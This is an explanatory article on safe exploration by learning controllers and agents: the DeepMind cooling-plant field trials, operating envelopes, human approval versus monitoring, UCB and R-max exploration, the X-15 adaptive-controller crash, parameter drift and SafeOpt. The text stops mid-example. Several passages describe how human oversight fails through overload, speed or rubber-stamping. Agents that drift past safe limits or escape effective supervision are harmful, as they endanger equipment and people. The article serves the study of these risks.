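# Unsafe exploration by learning systems and the limits of human supervision

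## Learning systems, safe operating limits and supervision

A learning system is a machine or program that changes its behaviour in response to the results it observes. Industrial controllers, robots and vehicles can work this way. So can language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose steps and carry them out with software tools. A system that keeps learning while it operates must sometimes take actions whose effects it cannot yet predict, and some of those actions are dangerous. Researchers call the problem of learning without doing damage "safe exploration".

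The obvious safeguard is supervision, in which a person or another program watches the system and approves, corrects or stops what it does. People are slow, they tire, and each can watch only a limited number of machines, so human supervision takes more work as the number of risky steps grows.

### A controller that learns to cool a building

A large building's cooling plant chills water, pumps it round the building to absorb heat, and releases the heat outdoors. Most plants follow fixed rules that engineers wrote from experience and basic physics. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learning controller used in place of such rules at a university campus and at a block with shops, flats and a clinic. The team came from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane.

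Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical score. Its basic vocabulary fits the plant easily:

- The **state** is what the controller observes, here 50 sensor measurements such as temperatures and water flow, taken every five minutes.
- An **action** is what it does next, here a choice of values for 12 settings, including the water temperature each chiller should aim for and the number of pumps to run.
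- The **reward** is the score. In the cooling plant it is the energy used in the five-minute step with a minus sign in front, so that less energy means more reward.
- The **policy** is the rule by which the system chooses an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy so that the total reward over time goes up.

A target such as the chiller's water temperature is called a set-point, and a simpler control loop inside the chiller holds the water at that temperature. The plant also has limits. In one case Luo and colleagues describe, the water supplied to the building must not be warmer than 45°F (about 7°C).

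Saving energy pushes the controller towards that limit, because a chiller uses less energy when it cools the water less. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of practice tasks on a simulated plant. In one of them, the controller sets only the chiller temperature, and the best policy is to choose the highest temperature available. A controller will therefore tend to run closer to the limit as it improves.

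The learning controller also has to find out where the savings are. This requires exploration, which means choosing an action partly for what it will reveal, as well as exploitation, which means choosing the action that looks best on present knowledge. The old rules at the two sites had held many settings constant, so the historical records could not show the effect of changing them. Luo and colleagues found that a neural network trained on those records often predicted energy use from the weather and the load without using the settings at all. They eventually trained only on data from the learning controller's own varied choices, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much data.

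The controller explores in 5% of its steps. It uses ten separately trained neural networks to predict how much energy each candidate action would use, and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions disagree. When exploiting, it adds the uncertainty to the predicted energy as a penalty. When exploring, it subtracts the uncertainty, which favours poorly understood actions, and then chooses at random, with lower scores more likely to be chosen. For example, suppose a familiar setting is predicted to use 500 kilowatts, give or take 5, and an unfamiliar one 502, give or take 20. When exploiting, the controller picks the familiar setting because it scores 505 against 522, but when exploring, it is more likely to choose the unfamiliar one, which scores 482 against 495.

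The controller used 9% less energy than the rule-based controller at one site and 13% less at the other. The comparison was fairly careful, since the team alternated the two controllers daily for three months and compared hours with similar weather and load. The body of evidence is still small, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts it as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

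### The operating envelope, and three versions of it

An operating parameter is a setting the system can change, such as a set-point, a speed or the gain of a controller (how strongly it reacts to an error). The operating envelope is the set of conditions and settings within which the system is known, or required, to be safe.

Process engineers have close equivalents. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) defines an *operating window* in its process-safety glossary as the limits and run time within which equipment can function without failure. Its entry on *Operating Limits* is looser, covering the values a plant normally keeps to, usually for quality or efficiency, though they may include safety limits. The *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* reserves "safe upper and lower limits" for the design limits of the equipment. The difference matters for learning because only some limits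 allow any violation. Luo and colleagues could tolerate a small amount of violation in their sensor limits. A catastrophe, by contrast, is an outcome that nobody can undo, or that the supervisor would not accept even once while the system learns.

"The" safe region of a plant is really several regions. One is the true safe region, which depends on the physics and which nobody sees directly. Another is the certified region, meaning the limits the designers wrote down. The learner works with a region of its own, made up of the actions its model predicts to be safe. In the cooling plant an action stays in that predicted region if the forecast temperature plus one unit of uncertainty is still within the limit. With a limit of 45°F, a forecast of 44.2 give or take 0.5 passes, and a forecast of 44.2 give or take 1.0 does not. (Where the data support such a region under stated assumptions, it is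 called a safe set.)

These regions differed in practice. The certified region at the two sites consisted of 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings, and the building managers had never had to write their limits down in this form. A manager could recognise a violation on seeing it but could not list every violation in advance. Some limits turned out to be too tight. Several times the old rules took actions that the list forbade the learning controller to take, and sometimes the limits contradicted one another and left no permitted action. The team worked with Trane to relax them.

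The opposite error, a limit that is too generous, is more dangerous. Chillers lose capacity over months and years as scale and dirt build up, and sensors lose their calibration. This is called drift, a gradual change that takes a system or its surroundings away from the state in which somebody tested it. A limit that suited clean equipment may be too generous for fouled equipment, even though nobody has changed the list.

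Faulty calibration can also move the learner's region. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the master sensor on the supply pipe, to which the 45°F limit applied. The controller learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still get 45°F at the master sensor. This was correct and saved energy. But if the master sensor had been reading 2°F too low, the same kind of learning would have kept its reading at 45°F while the water ran at 47°F, and no alarm based on that sensor would have gone off.

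*Safe AI* (2022) divides a system's operating context into known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe, and calls the known safe part the "safety envelope". Exploration is worthwhile because it can discover unknown safe settings, but risky because these can look exactly like unknown unsafe ones until the system tries them.

### What changes when a system adapts

"The system is still learning" can mean quite different things, and they call for different checks.

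Further training changes a neural network's weights, the numbers inside it, and new weights can alter its response to any situation. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day on all the data collected so far, so each day began with a slightly different policy. The software company Cursor does something similar with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It sends new versions to users throughout the day and trains on which suggestions they accept or reject. When Cursor described this process in a post, it needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather the data for the next training step.

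Controller parameters can change while the weights stay fixed. In the cooling plant, the learning controller chooses a set-point every five minutes, and that set-point is a parameter of the simpler loop inside the chiller. Such a change is comparatively easy to supervise because a person can read the number and a program can bound it. At one site, the chiller set-points had to lie between 40 and 52°F, and the controller never proposed a value outside that range. A set-point's effect on the rest of the plant was harder to guarantee because it depended on the weather and on a prediction.

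Language-model agents can also learn without changes to the model's weights. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) separates changes to the model from changes to its context, meaning the instructions and long-term memory that the agent consults. *ENGRAM* (2026) makes the same distinction in a table of published methods, with weight updates in one column and stored experience, skills or prompts in another. Some methods do both, while Memento, for example, keeps a memory of past cases and adapts without updating the model's weights. An agent like this can pass a test on Monday and act differently on Friday with the same weights, because it now retrieves a note that it wrote on Wednesday. A supervisor who approves only new versions of the model would miss the change.

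### Approval, monitoring and review

A person can supervise a learning system before, during or after it acts. In approval, often called "human in the loop", the system proposes each action and the person decides whether it goes ahead. In monitoring, or "human on the loop", the system acts while a person watches and can step in to stop it. In review, a person examines the record afterwards. Learning theorists also use the term "mentor" for a supervisor who shows the learner the acceptable action on request. Escalation means passing a decision from the system to a person.

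Operators at Google's data centres went from approving a program's actions to monitoring them within two years. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the 2016 system only made recommendations, which operators vetted and carried out by hand. The operators learned from it but found that it took too much effort and supervision. In the later version, the program controlled the cooling directly, and operators could switch it off at any time. Google narrowed the range in which the program could act and accepted smaller savings as a result. Gamble and Gao put the savings at around 30%, but this is the company's own figure and compares the system with past performance, not with a rival controller run on alternate days. Sources also disagree on whether the controller used reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues describe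 its algorithm as similar to theirs, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it without a public primary source.

The team combined several safeguards in the two commercial buildings. The building-management system checked each action and could modify it before the equipment received it. A mechanism that automatically replaces an unsafe action is called an override. If the learning controller broke a limit by more than the tolerable amount, the plant went back to the old rules until a person flipped a switch. The team also regularly compared the controller's decisions with those of the old rules, which is one way they discovered that some limits were too tight.

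In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) classify these arrangements by what they can achieve. They use "control" for measures that act before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight either reviews past events or works through policy and management to detect failures, correct them or give people a reason to avoid future ones. The term "supervision" covers both control and oversight.

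Monitoring falls partly on each side of this distinction. Manheim and Homewood call it active oversight and argue that it prevents nothing unless it is connected to a control. An operator overseeing the plant can watch the supply temperature rise, but needs a control, such as a switch that returns the plant to the old rules, to stop it. The operator must also understand the readings and be able to act before harm occurs. A fuel-injection system runs too fast for a person to do this. Supervision of a language model's changes to a complex program may fail because even the program's developers often cannot tell what a change will do.

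Requiring a person's approval can provide no real supervision, although it looks stronger because nothing happens without that person's consent. If the person's job is to accept whatever the computer proposes, Manheim and Homewood see only a "veneer of human oversight" on an automated process.

The value of review depends on whether the damage is reversible. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment that it discovers late, but nobody can reverse a catastrophe. For cases where no better measure exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying three rates: the share of cases the supervision covers, the share of faults it detects in those cases, and the share of detected faults it corrects. For example, if reviewers look at half of all actions, detect 80% of the faults in them and correct 90% of those, they correct 36% of all faults, which is lower than any of the three rates. These numbers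 are invented, and the paper is a conceptual review that measures none of the rates.

### Too many actions, or too fast

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a well-known early paper connecting exploration and supervision, sets out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. One is safe exploration, which is a problem because common exploration methods act at random or favour untried actions without regard to danger. Another is scalable oversight, the problem of training a system properly when it is impractical to have a person carefully judge its work every time. For example, a person might need hours to decide whether a robot had cleaned an office well, so designers train the robot using signs that are easier to check, such as visible dirt.

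"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists checking risky actions with a human as one remedy for unsafe exploration, but notes that this runs into the oversight problem. The system may need to take "too many exploratory actions for human oversight to be practical", or take them too fast for anybody to judge.

The cooling plant shows that these difficulties are separate. It takes one action every five minutes, or 288 a day, and with 5% exploration about 14 of them are exploratory. A person could check 14 actions a day. A hundred such plants would produce about 1,440 exploratory actions a day, or one a minute around the clock. The supervisor would then have reached the limit of fan-out, the number of systems one person can supervise acceptably well, even though each plant still acts only once every five minutes. Google's operators also complained about the effort rather than the pace.

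*Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) is mainly concerned with speed. Many systems are useful because they react faster than people can, so slowing them to human speed often removes the reason for using them. This argument is weak for a chiller, though it is strong for a car in traffic.

Amodei and colleagues pointed out that for human supervision of exploration to work, the system must judge well which exploratory actions are risky, so that it asks about those and takes the rest without asking. It must also have something safe to do while it waits for an answer. A cooling plant can return to its old rules for an hour, using some extra electricity, but a helicopter close to the ground cannot wait like this.

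## Why learning takes a system past its safe limits

A learning system can exceed its safe limits even when its sensors, code and goal are all correct. Exploration is the obvious cause, but exploiting what the system has already learned can also take it past a limit, because the most rewarding setting is often right beside one. Some controllers drift past their limits without exploring, by continually making small corrections.

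### Random and optimistic exploration

The simplest exploration rule is ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy). Let Q(s, a) be the system's current estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. At each step the system takes:

- with probability 1 − ε, the action with the highest Q(s, a)
- with probability ε, a random choice among all n available actions

Every action therefore has at least an ε/n chance of being chosen at each step, whatever its consequences. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. If putting the mop in the socket is one of four available actions and ε is 0.1, the robot will do it about once in 40 steps, however low its estimate of that action's value has fallen.

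*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) gives the example of a helicopter learning to hover, where ε-greedy exploration may lead to constant crashes. The paper uses the term "error state" for a state that ends the run with damage or injury, and defines the risk of any other state as the probability that the system, following its current policy, will end up in an error state. Risk therefore depends on the policy as well as the state. A helicopter one bad command away from the ground is at low risk under a policy that never gives that command, but at high risk under ε-greedy exploration, which will eventually give it.

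Other rules explore more purposefully by being optimistic about whatever the system has not tried. The R-max algorithm sets

Q(s, a) = R_max / (1 − γ), as long as the system has tried a in s fewer than m times.

Here R_max is the largest reward possible in one step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The fraction is the total discounted reward the system would earn if it received R_max at every step forever. R-max therefore assigns an unfamiliar action this maximum value until the system has tried it m times.

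Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules are less extreme. In the simplest version, the system picks the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c √(ln t / N(a)),

where Q(a) is the average reward from action a so far, t is the number of choices made in total, N(a) is how often the system has chosen a, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Suppose a controller has made 1,000 choices. It has used a familiar setting 400 times, with an average reward of 0.8, and an unfamiliar one 4 times, with an average of 0.3. With c = 1 the bonus is 0.13 for the familiar setting and 1.31 for the unfamiliar one, so the unfamiliar setting wins by 1.61 to 0.93 despite its poor results.

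Optimism works well where mistakes do little harm. When the system tries an unfamiliar action, either the action is good or the system learns that it is bad and lowers its estimate. But neither formula contains a term for danger, so the system lowers its estimate of a dangerous action only after taking it. Because ln t keeps growing, a system using a UCB rule also eventually repeats every action, including those that did badly. R-max stops after m trials, but even m = 1 is too many if one trial can destroy the machine.

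Changing the formula cannot fully remove this difficulty. As García and Fernández note, a system with no prior knowledge of a dangerous task has to enter a bad state before it can label that state as bad. They illustrate the tradeoff with a safe but mediocre helicopter controller that learns by adding random noise to its actions. Without noise, the helicopter never crashes but also never improves. With more noise, the controller finds better ways of flying, but the risk of damage rises.

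### When the best setting lies beside the limit

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* contains a small example of how exploitation leads a system to the limit of what is safe. A walker crosses a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between them are a cliff. The walker loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also puts it back at the start. The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 steps, while a route along the top row takes 17.

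Sutton and Barto compare two learning methods that both explore with ε = 0.1. They differ in how they value the square s′ that the walker reaches after earning reward r:

- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the value if the walker takes the best next action a′.
- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), the value of the next action a′ that the walker really takes, including the random ones.

Q-learning finds the route along the cliff edge, which would be the best route if the walker never slipped. The walker does slip while it is still exploring. Ten squares on the route lie directly above the cliff, and on each of them the walker steps down with probability 0.1/4, or 2.5%, so it falls on about one crossing in five. Sarsa includes those falls in its estimates and learns a longer route away from the edge. It collects more reward than Q-learning during learning, although its route would earn less if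 the walker stopped exploring.

Sarsa learns to stay away from the edge only because of its own random exploratory moves. If ε shrinks gradually to zero, both methods end up walking along the edge, which is the best path for a walker that makes no random moves. A gust of wind that was missing from the training grid would then push either of them off.

In the cooling plant from the previous section, energy savings also increased right up to the 45°F limit. Suppose the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 0.5°F. When it reads 44.0, the water is actually above 45 about 2% of the time, and when it reads 44.9, about 42% of the time. A controller that gains a little reward for every tenth of a degree will move towards the higher reading unless somebody builds a safety margin into the limit.

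### The X-15's adaptive controller

Engineers have sometimes deliberately built controllers to work near the limit. NASA's X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96, which changed its own gains in flight. The aircraft went from thick air to almost none and back within minutes. The same movement of a control surface produces far more force in thick air, so a gain that is right in thin air is much too strong in thick air.

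The MH-96 searched for the highest safe gain, as Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008). It measured the oscillation in its own output at the frequencies where instability would first appear, lowering the gain when the oscillation exceeded a fixed threshold and raising it otherwise. The controller could find the limit only by repeatedly approaching it, so the gain stayed close to its critical value throughout the flight. The high gain made the response quick and accurate, and pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with fixed gains.

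The X-15-3 crashed on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline. One minute after launch, arcing from the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The aircraft slowly turned away from its heading. Adams was using a display in a seldom-used mode and probably read it as if it were in the normal mode, while ground control kept telling him he looked "real good". At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. He came out of it half a minute later, upside down and diving. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later.

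Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, trace the loss of control to electrical, flight-control and instrument failures acting together. The adaptive controller, the MH-96, took away the chance of recovery, though it did not start this chain of events. It had a known tendency to oscillate at or near maximum gain. The three authors conclude that the oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. They also think he would very likely have survived if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction.

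Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight, representing the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, dived and developed the oscillation. A modern adaptive controller recovered from the same fault, and they conclude that with today's controllers every X-15 flight would have ended safely. The simulation does not fully support this conclusion, because it tested an assumed fault and did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. A better controller also would not have repaired the wiring or changed the display.

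### Parameter drift

The MH-96 stayed near a limit that it could detect. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that adaptive controllers could also move steadily towards a limit without any sign of it in their output. They examined controllers with published proofs of stability. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the basic structure of the plant, but real plants always have some fast behaviour that the model leaves out, such as vibration, and some disturbance, such as mains hum.

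These controllers compare the plant's output with the output the designer wants and call the difference the error, e. They change each parameter k at a rate proportional to w × e, where w is the signal that k multiplies, for instance the measured output. Once the error is zero, the parameter stops moving. A persistent disturbance, though, keeps the error from reaching zero, and it also shows up in w. Suppose

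w = b + c sin(ωt) and e = a sin(ωt + φ),

so that both contain a wave of the same frequency ω, with some shift φ between them. Most of the product averages out over a cycle, but two waves of the same frequency leave behind an average of ½ac cos φ. Unless φ is exactly a quarter of a cycle, this is not zero, and the parameter keeps moving in the same direction for as long as the disturbance lasts.

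Rohrs and colleagues simulated a plant that its designer believes has the simple transfer function 2/(s + 1). The real plant has an extra factor, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which represents fast, well-damped behaviour. The controller's feedback parameter starts at −0.65. Every negative value is stable on the designer's model, but the real plant is unstable below about −17. With a constant target and a modest sine-wave disturbance, the parameter kept drifting until the system became unstable. The output had appeared to settle into a small, steady ripple during the drift, so an operator watching only the output would have had little warning.

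A smaller disturbance delays the failure but does not prevent it. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so a disturbance one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as long to cause the failure. A short acceptance test could easily miss this. The failure comes from the accumulation of corrections that each follow the rule, not from exploration, since the controller never tries anything in order to learn from it.

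In the 1983 paper, Rohrs and colleagues combine proofs about the adaptation rule with an argument for instability that they admit is somewhat heuristic. They back this argument with simulations in which they had corrected some earlier errors, and conclude that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. When they published the work in a journal in 1985, the editor noted that it had already "spurred much discussion" and added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström. The result applies to rules that keep adapting with no bound on the parameters. A cap on the parameter at, say, −10 would have stopped the drift in the example, but choosing it requires some knowledge of the behaviour that the model left out.

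### Small risks across many machines

A rate of unsafe trials that seems tolerable in one machine can become a daily event in a fleet. Imagine a cooling plant that makes one decision a minute, or 1,440 a day. If 1% of decisions are exploratory, the plant tries about 14.4 settings a day for the sake of learning. If 1 in 20 untried settings is unsafe, the expected number of unsafe settings is

1,440 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.72 a day.

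For 1,000 such plants, the figure is 720 a day. The 1 in 20 is invented, but the number of exploratory decisions is realistic. The controller that Luo and colleagues ran also made about 14 exploratory decisions a day, though it made fewer decisions overall and explored in a larger share of them.

These averages assume that every exploratory trial has the same 1-in-20 chance of being unsafe. Estimating how the unsafe trials are spread over time also requires assuming that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of any other. A single plant would then have a 51% chance of at least one unsafe setting on any given day, and a more than 99% chance in a week. The fleet would have between about 670 and 770 unsafe trials on most days.

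Independence is a doubtful assumption for machines that run the same software. Suppose the untried settings are all harmless in ordinary weather and all unsafe in a heatwave, which comes on one day in 20. The average is still 720 unsafe trials a day, but there are 14,400 on a heatwave day and none on the others. A supervisor who planned for 720 a day would be overwhelmed during a heatwave and idle the rest of the time.

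Learning can lower the rate. If there were only 2,000 untried settings, 100 of them unsafe, and the plants shared their results immediately, the fleet would try them all in under four hours and would not need to repeat the 100 unsafe ones, as long as it remembered them. In practice, a setting that is safe on a cool morning may be unsafe on a hot afternoon or with a fouled chiller, so untried combinations of settings and conditions do not run out so quickly.

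Most unsafe settings in a cooling plant would only set off an alarm. If one in 10,000 caused permanent damage, a single plant would have such an accident about once every 38 years, and its owner might reasonably never think about the risk, but the fleet would have one every two weeks.

The same difficulty arises in philosophy. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes absolute prohibitions for AI systems, which require deciding how much risk of a forbidden outcome is small enough to ignore. A rule that considers each act separately would forbid one act that is certain to kill somebody but allow a series of acts that each carry a small risk of doing so. A hundred independent acts, each with a 1% risk, together have a 63% chance of killing at least one person. Barrington suggests tolerating less risk the more the system has already taken. For a fleet, the running total of risk would have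 to cover all the machines.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In Sutton and Barto's grid, the walker that falls off the cliff loses 100 points, gains some useful information, and returns to the start. Trial and error works because the learner survives its errors. Much of reinforcement learning theory takes this for granted by assuming an ergodic environment, one in which the system can get from any state to any other, so the system loses only time and reward when it makes a mistake.

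This assumption fails when equipment is seriously damaged. A plant whose water is too warm for ten minutes can cool it again, but a plant with a wrecked compressor cannot return to its earlier state by choosing different set-points. The damage also ends the learning, so the wrecked machine cannot use what it learned. Other machines may benefit if somebody passes the data on, which is one way fleets are safer than single systems.

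Developers usually avoid this problem by training systems in simulation, where a car can hit pedestrians without hurting anyone. Barrington gives three reasons why this is not enough. A simulation never reproduces every relevant feature of the world, so some behaviour that was harmless in simulation will be harmful outside it. People also want systems to keep exploring after deployment, when some actions must not happen even once. Finally, developers have less control over the data a system learns from after deployment, so it can pick up harmful behaviour. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned to be racist from the people who talked to it.

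### A theorem about trying everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that no learner, however clever, can meet one natural standard of thorough learning and still avoid disaster.

The standard is asymptotic optimality. Let V^π be the discounted reward that an agent with policy π can expect from now on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V* be the most that any policy could expect from the same position. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

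V* − V^π → 0 as time goes on, with probability 1.

An environment is computable if a program could calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy, which covers almost any world one can describe. A weaker version of asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best achievable, averaged over time, goes to zero.

The standard is lenient because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, so an agent stuck at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if nothing could get it out. Researchers already knew that agents which try to do nearly as well as was possible from the beginning will fall into traps. Cohen and colleagues showed that this more lenient standard is dangerous too.

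Their theorem requires the real environment to satisfy the No Heaven Assumption, which rules out any course of action whose value approaches 1, meaning near-maximal reward forever. The agent may still receive the maximum reward occasionally, even infinitely often. Without this assumption, an agent that had found such a course of action could stop exploring.

The main step is to show that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has endless opportunities to open a certain valve for five steps in a row, but does so only ten times. Now imagine a second environment that is identical until the valve has been open for five steps an eleventh time, after which every reward is the maximum. The agent never makes the eleventh attempt, so it observes the same things and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second environment, it therefore passes up perfect reward infinitely often,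 while its own value stays below 1. The gap between its value and the best achievable value does not go to zero, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the starting assumption.

The same argument applies after 11 attempts or 11 million. It covers any computable course of action, followed for any finite number of steps, from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump to find out, but he never did, so he could never be sure that he was not missing something wonderful.

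The proof of the theorem is short. Suppose that some course of action, begun in a recurring situation, causes an event E with probability at least p > 0. The agent will follow that course infinitely often. After N separate attempts, the probability that E has still not happened is at most (1 − p)^N, which goes to zero as N grows, however small p is. So every conceivable event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that from some time on the agent has no recurring opportunity to cause it with any fixed probability. If E is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", the authors' word for having lost the ability to do something that capable agents can normally do. The authors also proved a similar result for the weaker standard, about opportunities that recur regularly.

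### What the theorem implies for real machines

The mathematics does not determine when the disaster will happen, and for a single machine it may be very far off. For example, an ε-greedy system is not asymptotically optimal in general environments, but with a fixed ε it also eventually tries every finite sequence of actions. With four actions and ε = 0.1, a particular sequence of five actions, none of which the system would otherwise choose, has a probability of about one in 100 million at each step. At one step a minute, a single machine would take roughly 195 years on average to try that sequence, while a fleet of a thousand would take about 71 days. A finite lifetime therefore protects a single machine well against long, unlikely sequences, but it protects a fleet less well and gives almost no protection where a single wrong action is enough.

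"Incapacitated" also covers some acceptable outcomes. If a hardware interlock makes it impossible to overheat a boiler, overheating is inaccessible from the first day, and under the theorem the agent can explore forever without causing it. Cohen and colleagues note that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. The conclusion is most worrying for a general agent in the open world, where nobody can list all the dangerous events, let alone put an interlock on each one.

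Prior knowledge weakens the result further. The proof depends on an agent that cannot rule out any computable environment, even an absurd one where the eleventh turn of the valve leads to endless reward. If an engineer tells a controller that water above 45°F is never worth trying, the controller no longer needs to test that possibility. However, this protection depends on the knowledge being correct. Cohen and colleagues make this criticism of the ergodicity assumption, which is also prior knowledge and is false in dangerous places. An algorithm that relies on it may fail catastrophically because the assumption excludes the possibility of catastrophe.

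A system can also aim for less than asymptotic optimality. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to different descriptions of its world, updates them as it learns, and explores only when it expects a net gain. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of ½. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a 50% probability that this time never comes. Future rewards lose 10% of their weight with each step. At first, trying action 1 once has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that action 1 will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another trial then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries action 1 again.

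Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring in a dangerous world, although they propose an agent that hands its exploration over to a mentor. An agent that stops will never find out if action 1 becomes rewarding at step 500. Stopping also doesn't protect the agent at the start. The agent in the example tries action 1 at the first opportunity because none of its descriptions of the world includes the possibility that the action is fatal.

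## Exploring only where safety can be estimated

The agent with two actions could judge the danger of action 1 only by trying it. Engineers who tune a machine can usually estimate the danger of a setting before trying it, because similar settings tend to have similar effects. If a cooling plant runs safely with its water at 44°F, it will very probably run safely at 44.1°F. A learner can therefore start from a setting that engineers know to be safe and work outwards, trying a new setting only when nearby measurements indicate that it is within the safety limit.

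In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt, which many later methods extend. SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which tunes a machine in few trials by building a statistical model of the results so far. Some versions of Bayesian optimisation apply constraints only to the final answer. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) reserves the word "safe" for methods that must satisfy the constraints in every trial.

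### How SafeOpt works

Let f(x) be the unknown result of running the machine at setting x. Every trial must satisfy f(x) ≥ h, where h is a fixed safety threshold. In the original algorithm, f measures both performance and safety. For example, doctors stimulating an injured spinal cord want the strongest possible muscle response and never one below h. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to safety measures that are separate from performance, each with its own limit.

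The algorithm starts from a seed set S₀ of settings known to be safe, which somebody has to supply. It then estimates f with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), sets how closely the results at x and x′ are related. After t measurements y, the estimate at x and its variance are

μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ y

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x).

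Here K_t contains the kernel values between all pairs of settings tried so far, k_t(x) contains those between x and each tried setting, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the variance of the measurement noise.

Suppose a controller chooses a temperature set-point, and one measurement at 20°C gives a safety margin of 6 degrees. With a common kernel whose length scale (the distance over which results stay similar) is 2°C, a prior standard deviation of 6 degrees and noise of 0.3 degrees, the estimated margin is 6.0 ± 0.3 degrees at 20°C, 5.3 ± 2.8 at 21°C and 1.9 ± 5.7 at 23°C.

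SafeOpt turns these estimates into confidence intervals,

μ_{t−1}(x) ± √β_t σ_{t−1}(x),

where β_t controls their width. For each setting it keeps only the range that all the intervals so far have in common. Call the bottom of this range l_t(x) and the top u_t(x).

The algorithm also needs a limit on how fast safety can change. It assumes a known number L, called a Lipschitz constant, such that f never changes by more than L times the distance d(x, x′) between two settings. A new setting x′ joins the safe set S_t if, for some x already in the set,

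l_t(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ h.

In words, x′ must be safe even if f at x is as low as the data allow and falls as steeply as possible on the way to x′.

Within the safe set, SafeOpt considers two groups of settings:

- Potential maximisers could be the best setting, because u_t(x) is at least as high as the largest l_t in the safe set.
- Potential expanders could enlarge the safe set, because u_t(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside it.

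SafeOpt next tries the setting with the widest interval in either group. It is therefore pessimistic about which settings it may try and optimistic about which of those are worth trying, whereas the R-max and UCB rules are optimistic about both.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial in the run is safe and the algorithm eventually finds a setting within ε of the best one it could safely reach. The designer chooses δ and ε. The guarantee applies to each machine's run separately, so with δ = 0.01, a fleet of 1,000 independently tuned machines could still have about ten that make an unsafe trial.

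Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on artificial functions, recorded film ratings, and recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal cord injuries. SafeOpt explored much of the reachable safe set and very rarely made an unsafe choice, while an ordinary UCB method soon made one. SafeOpt chose among existing records, so its choices put no animal at risk.

### A safe expansion and an unsafe one

The cooling example shows how much depends on L. Suppose the true margin at set-point x is 26 − x degrees and measurements have no noise. The engineer cautiously assumes a maximum slope of 2, twice the true slope.

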